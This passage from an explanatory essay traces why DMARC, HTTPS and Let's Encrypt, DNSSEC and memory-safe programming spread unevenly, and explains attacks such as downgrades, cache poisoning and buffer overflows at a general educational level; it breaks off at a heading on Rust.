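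Mailing lists are harder to accommodate. When a bank employee posts to one, the list's software often adds a footer or puts the list's name in the subject line, and either change can break the signature. The software also typically makes itself the envelope sender so that it receives error reports. SPF then passes for the list's domain, which does not match the bank's.

| Message with the bank's address in "From" | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
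|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly by the bank | passes | passes | passes |
| Forged by the attacker | passes for the attacker's domain | passes for the attacker's domain | fails |
| Forwarded unchanged by the university | fails | passes | passes |
| Altered and sent on by a mailing list | passes for the list's domain | fails | fails |

The employee's post fails DMARC just as the forgery does, so a receiver that follows the bank's policy rejects both. Herr and Levine add that the list's software may treat the rejections as a sign that the subscribers' addresses no longer work and remove them from the list. Like the Polish network in the routing simulations, these subscribers are harmed by a protection that somebody else adopted.

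The 2026 standard tells receivers never to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy. Without other evidence, they must treat "reject" as "quarantine". The standard also advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists against publishing "reject", and tells any that still want to to try "none" for at least a month and then "quarantine" for the same length of time. Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

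Mailing lists worked around the problem by replacing the author's address in the "From" line, often with the list's. So a protection meant to make the "From" line trustworthy has led honest intermediaries to rewrite it. Engineers have spent a decade looking for something better. The best-known attempt, Authenticated Received Chain, has each server that handles a message record and sign the results of its checks. The protocol was ready in 2019, but according to Herr and Levine, neither it nor any alternative is widely used.

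The update took years. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), serious work began shortly after that protocol was finished. The new documents came out on 20 May 2026 and put DMARC on the IETF's standards track for the first time. The working group argued vigorously over whether to drop SPF from DMARC, partly because lax enforcement has led many domain owners to publish extremely broad lists of permitted servers, but it did not reach agreement. It also kept to a rule that additions should not change the meaning of already published records.

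Even a perfect DMARC system would not stop a good deal of fraud, because a pass shows only that a domain's owner authorised its use, not that the owner is honest. An attacker can pass by registering a domain that looks like a bank's, or by using his own address and putting the bank's name in the part of the "From" line meant for a person's name.

### Keeping mail private

Authentication does not keep a message private. Anyone who can see a DKIM-signed message in transit can read it unless it is also encrypted, and SMTP originally sent everything as plain text.

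The most common protection is opportunistic encryption between servers. When a sending server connects, the receiving server announces whether it supports Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same encryption that protects websites. If it does, the two encrypt the connection; otherwise, the sender delivers the message unencrypted. This is easy to introduce gradually, because any two upgraded servers can protect their traffic while old servers keep working. But the announcement is unencrypted, so an attacker who controls part of the route can delete it, and the sender will then send the message unencrypted, as it would to an old server. This is a downgrade attack, like the one on signed routes, and it works because the sender has to work with servers that lack the protection.

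Portland State University's course page *Email Security* describes two ways to prevent this. With MTA-STS, a domain publishes a policy requiring senders to use encryption. A sending server stores the policy for later deliveries, but its first contact with the domain remains exposed. With DANE, a domain publishes its server's certificate in the DNS. This protects the first contact too, but it requires DNSSEC, a signed version of the DNS. Few domains have adopted MTA-STS. PowerDMARC, which sells email security, examined several hundred US domains for its 2026 report and found that only 1.7% used MTA-STS, while 95.8% had a DMARC record.

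A server could refuse all unencrypted mail, but it would lose contact with every server that cannot encrypt. In an IETF discussion of new guidance for mail software, Resnick replied in *draft-ietf-emailcore-as-28 ietf last call Secdir review* that anyone may ship a product that does this, since the standards are voluntary. The only warning in the draft was that such a product "will not be interoperable".

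Encryption between servers leaves the message readable on every server it passes through, including the provider's. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the recipient's key can unlock the message. The IETF published an early system, Privacy-Enhanced Mail (PEM), in 1993, but hardly anybody used it. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and S/MIME became more widely used, but ordinary email users still rarely use them.

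With PGP, each person creates a pair of keys and has to get the public one to everyone who might write to them. Privacy Guides' *Email Security* (2025) describes a partial remedy, Web Key Directory, which lets a sender's mail program fetch the recipient's key from a server. S/MIME uses certificates from a recognised authority. Privacy Guides calls these "expensive and annoying" to obtain and judges S/MIME unworkable for most people outside business. Neither system has forward secrecy, so anyone who steals a private key can also read every old message encrypted to it.

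The adoption rule suggests that better software would not have been enough. If only one person installs PGP, they have nobody to send encrypted messages to, so s is about zero, and the benefit comes only as their correspondents install it too. Companies are an exception because they can issue certificates to all their staff at once. SPF, DKIM and DMARC also need far fewer decisions. One administrator can set them up for 10,000 employees, none of whom has to do anything or know about it. Klensin may well have been right that only end-to-end methods offer real security, but those methods depended on users' cooperation, which domain-level checks did not require.

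End-to-end encryption also conflicts with filtering, since a provider cannot scan the contents of a message it cannot read. Filtering had become essential by then, so adding confidentiality would have weakened a protection people already relied on.

### The rules of 2024

By 2022 the remaining obstacle to authentication was that senders could skip it and still reach their readers. Google began to change this by requiring some form of authentication for every message sent to a Gmail address. Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%.

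In October 2023 Google, with Yahoo's backing, announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those who send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these senders had to let recipients unsubscribe with one click. They also had to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages, according to Suped's *How will the Google and Yahoo 2024 email sending changes impact email*. Google and Yahoo may reject mail that does not comply or send it to the spam folder.

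This is the mandate that Ozment and Schechter listed among their remedies, although no government issued it. A company's benefit from authenticating its mail now included access to Gmail and Yahoo inboxes. For most businesses, that access was worth more than the cost of authenticating, whatever other companies did, so their adoption no longer depended on reaching a tipping point.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a 65% reduction, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the percentage and the count refer to the same comparison, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. The figures do not distinguish senders who fixed their systems from those whose mail Google stopped accepting, and Valimail has a commercial interest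 in promoting authentication because it sells authentication services. However, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* also found wider adoption across a broader sample, with valid DMARC records at 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023 and 47.7% in 2025.

Counts like these can mislead because they sometimes jump temporarily and depend heavily on the sample. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* describes surges of up to millions of records that appeared within months and then mostly vanished. In some cases a single registrar or large operator had published a policy for all its domains at once. The table gives the share of domains that publish any DMARC policy, and the share that enforce one by asking for quarantine or rejection. The Internet Society published the first row using data from Palisade, an email-security vendor, and the last row comes from DMARCguard's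 *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026).

| Domains examined | Date | Publish a policy | Enforce a policy | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,300 of the top web domains | 14 August 2026 | 58.1% | about 37% | Palisade, in Internet Society |
| Fortune 500 companies | early 2026 | 95% | over 80% | EasyDMARC |
| Top 1.8 million domains | early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% | EasyDMARC |
| 5.5 million domains | 2026 | 30.4% | 12.8% | DMARCguard |

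Most large companies now enforce DMARC, but in the two largest samples, more than half of the domains with a policy have one that requests no action when a message fails. Such a policy still provides the domain owner with useful reports. It also counts as a DMARC record, so requiring senders to have a record may increase publishing more than enforcement. Owners whose staff use mailing lists have good reason to keep this kind of policy, as the standard advises.

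SPF is more common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Of the domains that have an SPF record but cannot receive mail, 53.1% use it to declare that no server may send mail in their name, which is about the easiest protection against forgery a domain owner can set up.

### Who decides what arrives

Email survived spam and forgery without a new foundation. A server that follows the 1982 commands can still deliver a message, and people can still write to strangers without prior arrangement. But the companies that receive the most mail now do much of the work of deciding which senders to believe. InboxAlly's *What are the 2024 Gmail and Yahoo bulk sender requirements?* claims that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo together handle the majority of consumer and business email. It gives no figures, though the response to the 2024 rules suggests that few bulk senders can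 manage if even two of these companies reject their mail.

DMARC fits this arrangement because a domain's policy is only a request, and the receiver makes the final decision. It can accept a message that fails the check or refuse one that passes, and it typically combines the result with its own filters and records of the sender's past behaviour. A provider with billions of messages to learn from can do this much better than a small organisation with one server.

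Klensin warned in 2008 that although any site may refuse mail for its own reasons, excessive refusals would threaten one of email's strengths, its ability to reach everybody. The large providers have so far used this power mainly against senders most users would be glad to lose. But the thresholds of 5,000 messages and 0.3% complaints are company policy, and Google and Yahoo can change them without asking the IETF or the affected senders.

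## Why web encryption spread and signed domain names did not

Web pages, like early email, originally crossed the Internet as plain text that any machine along the way could read or change. Nearly all are now encrypted in transit. The Domain Name System (DNS), which browsers consult before loading most pages, had a similar weakness. A standard for correcting it existed by 2005, but few domain owners use it. Engineers had working cryptography for both problems long before either fix could have become common.

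### What a browser checks

The web's original protocol, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), carries a browser's requests and the server's replies without encryption. Whoever runs the network in between, such as a café or an Internet provider, can see what a visitor reads and types, and can alter the pages they receive. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, gives as examples mass surveillance and censorship by governments, Internet providers that inserted advertisements, and network devices that inserted malicious code.

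HTTPS sends the same messages through TLS. When the browser connects, the server presents a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority that ties a domain name to a public key. Every browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts. The browser checks the signature, checks that the name is the one the visitor asked for, and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't prove that it holds the private key. The browser and server then agree on keys and encrypt everything that follows.

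The simplest kind of certificate proves only that the applicant controlled the domain. The authority might ask the applicant to put a particular file on the website, then fetch it. The owner may still be a criminal, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites use HTTPS. Authorities also sell certificates for which they check the organisation's identity, but Aas and colleagues cite research showing that visitors don't notice the difference.

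HTTP and HTTPS use separate numbered ports, so a server can offer both, and each site could upgrade when it chose. Once a site is ready, it redirects HTTP requests to its HTTPS address. That first request is still unencrypted, and an attacker who intercepts it can suppress the redirect, the same kind of downgrade that affects mail servers. To reduce the risk, a site can use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to make browsers connect to it only over HTTPS in future. Browsers also come with a list of sites whose operators have requested this in advance, which protects the first visit too.

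### Seventeen years after the standard

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and the IETF published it as a standard in 2000. For a long time it was used mainly for payments, where the card industry required it, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, found that half of the top websites still used HTTP by default in February 2017. Smaller sites were much further behind. In a list of nearly a million, 40% offered HTTPS and 10% made it the default.

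Encryption itself had come to take little computing power, but certificates were still expensive and hard to set up. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name, and $766 for one covering all the names under a domain. An administrator had to choose a product, generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, and configure the server. Installation alone often took over an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were so badly set up that some browsers could not reach the site. Site owners gained little from doing this work correctly, because most of the harm from unencrypted traffic fell on visitors.

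### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt is a free certificate authority. Two groups, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, began working on the idea separately and joined forces in 2013. The service opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Software on the web server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain, and renews the certificate before it expires, with no person involved on either side. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to discourage manual renewal.

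Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, argue that the service had to be both free and automatic. A certificate authority can afford to give away millions of certificates only if nobody has to process them by hand, and a hosting company can hardly automate certificates for all its customers if it has to arrange a payment for each one. The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services.

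Let's Encrypt's certificates also had to work in existing browsers. IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to sign Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so nearly every browser accepted Let's Encrypt from the start. DANE, the scheme for publishing certificates in the DNS, might also have freed websites from paying for them, and its standard appeared three years earlier. But no major browser supported DANE, so sites had no reason to publish the records, and without those records browser makers had no reason to add support.

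Many site owners never made a decision about HTTPS. By 2019, around 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and roughly half of the domains with its certificates had got them through a plugin for a single control panel, cPanel. However, *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains were using the certificates they had obtained.

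### Browser warnings

In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to all HTTP pages in July 2018. Such a label barely inconveniences visitors, but a shop whose customers see it may lose sales. The warnings therefore gave site owners a reason of their own to fix what had been mostly their visitors' problem.

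People overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection. Since October 2026, Chrome has also asked all users for permission before opening a public HTTP site for the first time, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). It makes an exception for devices such as home routers, which cannot get an ordinary certificate. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such prompt in a given week.

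Google could not have introduced the prompt ten years earlier, because 55–70% of page loads in Chrome were plain HTTP in 2015 and users would have faced warnings all day. Browser makers gained power over websites as more sites adopted HTTPS, and Let's Encrypt had made some of that adoption possible, so it is hard to separate the browser makers' contribution from that of Let's Encrypt.

### The federal order

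In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS and HSTS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a technology team within the government, tracked about 1,000 .gov domains. The share using HSTS rose from 2% before the order to 43% by January 2017, with a sharp rise in the final month. By comparison, a Mozilla scan of the million most popular sites in October 2016 found HSTS on about 3%.

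18F helped agencies comply, so it had an interest in reporting success. Its figures were also lower for the 26,000 subdomains it knew about. Still, of the three changes, the order has the clearest evidence, because the rest of the web serves as a comparison group. Agencies had the same browsers and free certificates as everybody else, but they also had a deadline. However, a thousand domains are a tiny part of the web, so the order could not have changed the worldwide figures much by itself.

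### How much each change contributed

According to Google, the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the type of device, to 95–99% around 2020. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share has barely changed since, and that most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses such as office intranets. Firefox's share is lower. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, puts it at around 80% worldwide, up from below 30%, and close to 95% in the United States.

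The warnings of 2017 cannot account for the first part of the rise in HTTPS. By November 2016, more than half of the pages loaded by desktop users already came over HTTPS (Chromium Blog, 2016). Let's Encrypt cannot directly account for most of the rise in page loads either. In September 2019 it was responsible for only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox, because the largest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. Connections are not the same as page loads, but 3.7% is far from a majority. Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to a very large number of small sites, each with few visitors. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most page visits used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites supported it.

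Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. These sites are larger and longer-lived than most, so the sample understates the change among small sites.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Share | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before launch | 62,142 | 44% | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 40% | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 34% | 8,199 |
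| January 2018 | 30,115 | 21% | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 14% | 30,229 |

The number of unencrypted sites was already falling before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect. It fell by 14% in the first full year of free certificates and by 38% in the next eleven months, which began just after the first browser warnings. The faster decline is what would be expected if the warnings worked, but Let's Encrypt was also becoming easier to use, and about 10,000 more of these sites were using it by the end of those eleven months. Some of its new users had switched from other certificate authorities. Among long-standing popular sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 75% had previously had HTTPS through another authority.

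Other factors also helped HTTPS spread. Revelations about surveillance had made encryption a public issue, Google ranked HTTPS pages slightly higher in its search results, and browsers reserved some new features for HTTPS sites. Local conditions mattered too. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were over HTTPS in the United States and 29% in South Korea, although both countries had the same browsers and access to the same certificates. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says of Let's Encrypt's part in the change that "we can't claim all the credit". The data support this. They fit an account in which cheap certificates made it reasonable to pressure site owners and the pressure then brought in many of those who remained, but they do not show how much each cause contributed.

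### Poisoning the directory

A computer that needs the address of www.example.org usually queries a resolver, a server run by an Internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver queries one of the DNS's root servers, which refers it to the servers for .org. Those refer it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. The resolver then keeps the answer in a temporary store, or cache, and uses it to answer other queries for that name until it expires.

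The original DNS protocol does not sign its answers. A resolver recognises a genuine reply mainly by checking that it repeats a number the resolver put in its question. In an attack called cache poisoning, someone who cannot see the question can send many forged replies with guessed numbers, hoping that one with the right number arrives before the real answer. If one does, the resolver stores a false address and sends every user who looks up that name there.

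To forge a DNS answer, an attacker had to guess the right number out of only 65,536 before the genuine answer arrived. Engineers had thought caching offered some protection, because an attacker who failed would have to wait until the genuine answer expired, perhaps a day later, before trying again. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid this delay by asking about a succession of nonexistent names within a domain. Each name allowed a new attempt, and a single success, which could come within seconds, could redirect the whole domain.

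Kaminsky told the major software vendors privately, and in July 2008 they released a coordinated patch. Resolvers began sending each query from a randomly chosen port, which a forger also had to guess, raising the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to as many as four billion. As with TCP's sequence numbers, this makes guessing harder but doesn't authenticate anything, and it doesn't stop an attacker who can see the query. But any operator could install the patch alone and benefit the same day, which made a more thorough solution much less urgent.

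### A chain of signatures

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a resolver check answers cryptographically. The owner of example.org creates two pairs of keys. One pair is used to sign the domain's records, including its addresses, and the other to sign the list of keys. The owner then gives .org a fingerprint of the second pair's public key, which .org publishes and signs with its own key. The root publishes and signs a fingerprint of .org's key. Resolvers come with the root's public key, so they can verify each step from the root down to the address of www.example.org. To forge an answer, an attacker would need the private key of example.org or of a domain above it.

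If the fingerprint is missing from .org, the chain breaks. Even if the signatures on example.org are valid, the resolver cannot verify the key and treats the domain as unsigned. Owners usually have to submit fingerprints through a registrar, the company that sold them the name. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) describes registrars that do not accept fingerprints, or accept them without checking whether they are valid. Engineers once tried to solve this with a separate central registry of keys, but then everyone had to rely on whoever ran the registry.

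Even when the chain of signatures is unbroken, most computers rely on their resolver to check it, and the resolver reports success by setting a single flag in its reply. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) points out that an attacker between the computer and the resolver can send a false answer with the flag set. The attacker can also replay an old answer while its signature remains valid. DNSSEC does not hide which names people look up.

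### Who signs and who checks

Bucknall and colleagues put DNSSEC adoption below 10% in 2026, more than two decades after the standard was published. Full deployment is even rarer. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* repeats an older count in which only 0.31% of .org domains were fully compliant, while more than 1% had partly deployed DNSSEC.

Checking signatures is more common than signing domains. Measurements by APNIC suggested that in 2023 around 30% of the world's Internet users relied on resolvers that validate signatures. One company that runs a large resolver can switch on validation for millions of people, whereas signing requires a decision for each domain. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which covers 465,755 resolvers, found that their success in validating signatures varied with the cryptographic algorithm. Under current standards, operators are to treat two old algorithms as unsupported,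 so a domain signed only with those gets no more protection than an unsigned one.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed the name and the user's resolver checks the signature. Suppose 5% of lookups are for signed names and 30% of users have resolvers that check signatures. If these are independent, DNSSEC protects 1.5% of lookups. An owner who signs today protects at most 30% of users, and a resolver that starts checking protects its users on only 5% of their lookups.

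### Whether HTTPS makes DNSSEC unnecessary

Critics of DNSSEC argue that HTTPS already defeats the attack that matters most. If a poisoned resolver sends a customer of bank.example to a thief's server, the browser shows an error instead of the page, because the thief does not have the bank's private key. HTTPS also protects the customer if an attacker hijacks the route to the correct address, which DNSSEC can't detect. In their view, an owner who signs a domain gains little extra protection and risks an outage, because a bad or expired signature stops the name from resolving for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Critics also dislike having to trust whoever runs each top-level domain, since a site can change certificate authorities much more easily than it can change its name.

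Defenders of DNSSEC reply that HTTPS itself depends on the DNS. When a certificate authority checks who controls bank.example, it looks the name up in the DNS. An attacker who can poison or redirect that lookup may obtain a genuine certificate for the bank, and customers' browsers will then accept the attacker's server. Aas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Let's Encrypt responded by experimenting with checks from several networks at once, so that an attacker would have to deceive most of them. Public logs of certificates also let domain owners spot false ones. These measures don't stop every attack, because the initial proof of control has no cryptographic protection. DNSSEC could provide some if the domain is signed and the authority validates the signatures.

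Defenders of signed domain names also point to uses beyond the browser, such as email. Mail servers use the DNS to find where to deliver messages, and often don't require a valid certificate from the receiving server. SPF lists, DKIM keys and DMARC policies are also DNS records.

The critics of signing have the better case when it comes to ordinary websites, because HTTPS gives the owner most of the protection without the risk of a botched signature. The defenders are right that signing helps secure mail and the issuing of certificates, but much of that benefit goes to the system as a whole, so an owner deciding whether to sign has little reason to consider it.

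### Why the outcomes differed

DNSSEC's software is free and it never required anyone to buy a certificate, so price explains at most part of its slow spread. Administration is a bigger burden, because it involves registrars, parent domains and regular key changes, and it may become harder. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) reports that signatures that can withstand future quantum computers are often too large for a normal DNS reply, which would slow lookups and make signing and checking more demanding. Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies removed most of the comparable work for HTTPS. Such help has been patchier for DNSSEC, although the national registries of the Netherlands and Sweden offered discounts for signed names and have had much higher signing rates than most of the world.

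The larger difference is the benefit to a lone adopter, which is s in the adoption rule. A website that installed a certificate in 2016 immediately protected nearly every visitor, whether or not other websites had done the same, because browsers had supported HTTPS for years. Signing a domain protects nobody until resolvers check the signatures, and by the time many did, HTTPS already provided much of the same protection.

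IPv6, the successor to the original Internet Protocol, was even harder to adopt alone. The IETF standardised it in 1998, mainly to provide more addresses. But a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an older IPv4 address. Early adopters had to keep running IPv4 as well, or pay for machines to translate between the two, and IPv6 let them reach almost nothing new. Bucknall and colleagues report that IPv6 serves around 50% of Internet users in 2026. An HTTPS website, by contrast, could keep serving HTTP to anyone who needed it until the owner was ready to stop.

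The White House ordered federal agencies to adopt both retrofits. In August 2008, weeks after Kaminsky's disclosure, it told them to sign their .gov domains by the end of 2009. Its order on HTTPS came nearly seven years later. The wider Internet did not follow the government in signing domains. A few browser makers could also penalize every site that refused to adopt HTTPS, much as Google and Yahoo later did with bulk mailers. No one has similar power over domains that don't adopt DNSSEC. The operator of a large resolver can reject bad signatures, but if it rejected unsigned domains, its users would lose most of the Internet and could switch to another resolver within minutes.

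## C and the cost of missing memory safety

Bell Labs developed the C programming language in the early 1970s for writing the Unix operating system. C lacks memory safety, a guarantee that a program accesses only the memory it is entitled to, and programmers have since written billions of lines of code in C and its successor C++. Routing, email and domain names are hard to protect largely because many independent parties have to act, but a program's owner can, in principle, add memory safety alone by rewriting the program in a safer language. For a large program, however, this has usually cost more than anyone would pay.

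### How a long name creates an administrator

A C program might store a user's name beside a marker that shows whether the user is an administrator:

```
struct account {
    char name[8];
    char is_admin;
};

struct account a = {0};

for (int i = 0; i <= 8; i++)
    a.name[i] = input[i];
```

The program reserves eight bytes for the name and one for the marker, and sets them all to zero. The loop then copies in the name the user typed, which the program holds in a longer array padded with zeros. The programmer meant to copy eight characters, numbered 0 to 7, but wrote "<=" instead of "<", so the loop runs nine times. There is no name[8], but C doesn't check for this, so the program counts eight bytes from the start of the name and writes to the marker.

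Suppose the user is called Alexandra.

| Byte | Belongs to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | name | zeros | A l e x a n d r |
| 8 | is_admin | 0 | 97, the code for "a" |

C treats any nonzero number as true, so the program now treats Alexandra as an administrator. A user called Penelope would never trigger the error, because the ninth byte written for her name is a zero. The program therefore passes every test that uses names of eight letters or fewer. The C standard leaves the effect of such a write undefined, so a compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) may produce a program that does something else.

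A buffer overflow is a write past the end of an array. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of memory errors by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, gives a similar example with a variable that marks whether a user is an administrator. Another common error is use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory but later uses a pointer (a stored address) to it. If another part of the program has since put its own data there, the program reads or changes the wrong data.

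### Languages that checked

In 1963, Tony Hoare's team at Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer, delivered an ALGOL 60 compiler that solved the overflow half of this problem. Each time a compiled program used an array, it checked that the position was within the array's limits, and stopped with an error message if it wasn't. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that the company later asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off for speed. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors happened in real use. He noted with "fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson in 1980.

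Those customers had far slower machines than the programmers who later went without checks, so the slowdown can't have been prohibitive for everyone. But they were worried about wrong results and had no attackers to think about. Hoare also took from his time on the ALGOL committee the broader principle that a language should make as many errors as possible impossible to write or certain to be caught before the program runs, even if programs become longer.

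The designers of Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965, made security a primary goal from the start. They expected many users with conflicting interests to share one computer and need protection from each other. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) revisited a security evaluation of Multics that they had helped carry out for the US Air Force. They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems.

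"Thirty Years Later: Lessons from the Multics Security Evaluation" credits much of Multics's near absence of buffer overflows to its programming language. The Multics team considered BCPL, an ancestor of C, but chose PL/I. In PL/I, a programmer has to give every piece of text a maximum length, and the compiled program cuts off whatever does not fit. With a limit of eight characters, "Alexandra" would become "Alexandr". In C, a program finds the end of a text by searching for a zero byte, and nothing records how much memory is available for the text.

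The hardware also helped protect against overflows. The processor would not run anything stored as data, which defeats most attacks that begin with an overflow. Running past the end of a memory segment almost always caused an error instead of reaching the next segment. The stack, where a program keeps track of its unfinished functions, grew in the direction that made overflows less likely to do harm.

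Multics shows that designers could avoid C's most characteristic flaw before C was in wide use, though Multics was not secure in general. During the evaluation, published in 1974, the Air Force team secretly planted a back door in the developers' copy, and the manufacturer unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report contained a hint.

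The evaluation also led to a retrofit of stricter access controls, which the manufacturer shipped to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Makers of other operating systems sold similar additions as options, and many application developers never knew they existed. Karger and Schell add that the structure of those other systems made such additions awkward.

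### Why C spread anyway

Multics was big for its time, with a core of about 628 kilobytes in 1973. Unix and C could run on much smaller machines, and Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* argues that this is why they spread. Gabriel worked on Lisp, a language whose designers tried to get everything right, including correctness and completeness. He called the opposite approach "worse is better". Its followers prioritize a simple implementation and accept a product that does perhaps half of what users want.

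Gabriel illustrates the difference with a conversation between two programmers, one from MIT and one who worked on Unix. They discuss what should happen when a program asks the operating system to do something slow and an interruption arrives halfway through. The MIT programmer thought the system should back out and restart the request. Unix instead ended the request early and sometimes returned an error code, which the program had to notice before trying again. This kept Unix simple, but every programmer who wrote for it had to remember the check. C made the same trade with memory, keeping the compiler easy to write by leaving programmers to check lengths themselves.

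According to Gabriel, C and Unix spread everywhere because a simple language is easy to port, even to the half of computers that are worse than the median. This gave people who wanted to improve a compiler more reason to work on C than on Lisp. Meanwhile, programmers got used to giving up some safety for speed. He expected users to eventually demand improvements until the product was almost right.

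Gabriel admits to caricaturing the worse-is-better approach, and his essay argues from experience, without measurements. Still, his argument fits the history of both C and TCP/IP's victory over OSI. His prediction about improvement was half right. C compilers became excellent at producing fast programs, but the language never gained the missing checks, because old programs relied on their absence.

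### Four defences and their gaps

Engineers who could not replace C tried to make its errors harder to exploit. Attackers usually want a program to run instructions of their choice. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it should return to afterwards on the stack, often close to the function's arrays. In the classic attack, an overflow replaces this address with the location of instructions that the attacker has sent as data.

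A stack canary is a secret number that the program places between a function's arrays and its return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, which the program checks before the function returns. But if an error lets the attacker choose where to write, the attacker can skip the canary. Many attacks instead change one of the other stored addresses that tell a program which code to run next.

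Multics had non-executable memory, which prevents the processor from running data as instructions. Karger and Schell complained in 2002 that many operating systems had only just begun to use it. Attackers responded by chaining together short pieces of code already in the program to do something its programmers never intended.

Address randomisation makes those pieces hard to find by moving the program's parts to different places in memory. However, an attacker can often use a memory error to read as well as write, and one leaked address may reveal the layout. Browsers are especially exposed because they run scripts from web pages, and a malicious script can learn the address and adjust the attack as it runs.

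Control-flow checks compare each jump in a running program with a list of permitted destinations. Tools build this list in advance, so they have to include every destination that could be correct. If fifty places in a program call a function, the list may let the function return to any of the fifty, although only one is correct at a given moment. Keeping a second, separate copy of the return addresses fixes this weakness but takes more time.

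None of the four defences would have stopped Alexandra from becoming an administrator. The extra byte does not overwrite the canary or any address, and the program runs only its own instructions in their proper order. Randomisation may move the whole record, but the marker still comes directly after the name.

A program can avoid the whole problem by recording every pointer's limits and whether its memory is still in use, then checking both each time it uses the pointer. Szekeres and colleagues describe a pair of tools, SoftBound and CETS, that do this for existing C code and come with a formal proof. Together the tools more than double the running time. The slowdowns below are rough, because Szekeres and colleagues collected them from the tools' developers, who used different machines and test programs.

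| Protection | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In wide use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Address randomisation, basic | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Address randomisation of the whole program, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | no |
| Control-flow checks | 16% | 45% | no |
| Full memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | 300% | no |

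Only protections that barely slowed programs down came into general use. Szekeres and colleagues put the practical limit at an overhead of roughly 10%. Forms of control-flow checking with lower overhead have since reached major operating systems, but full memory-safety checking of old C code is still used mostly for testing.

Memory protections for C caused compatibility problems as well as slowing programs down. A protected program usually has to share memory with older libraries that lack the protection. If such a library changes a pointer without updating the recorded limits, a false alarm can stop a program that was working correctly. Write Integrity Testing, one of the tools in the survey, slowed programs by only about 10% on average but still went unused, which Szekeres and colleagues blame on problems of this kind. Backward compatibility limited what engineers could add to C, much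 as it did with email.

### Whose flaws were 70% memory errors

Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws in its own products were memory errors, and Google's Chrome team has reported about the same share for serious flaws in its browser. Both companies had written most of that software in C and C++. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025), which compares memory errors with attacks on language models, gives the 70% figure for all vulnerabilities reported each year. That is too broad, because many reported flaws are in websites, whose programmers mostly use languages that already check memory.

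The US cybersecurity agency CISA words the claim more carefully. As Cybersecurity Dive quotes it, two-thirds of vulnerabilities "in memory-unsafe languages" are memory errors. So the figure indicates how much the owner of a large C or C++ program might gain from memory safety, but it doesn't apply to software as a whole. Even so, the FBI and CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects were written in memory-unsafe languages.

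### How Rust rules the errors out

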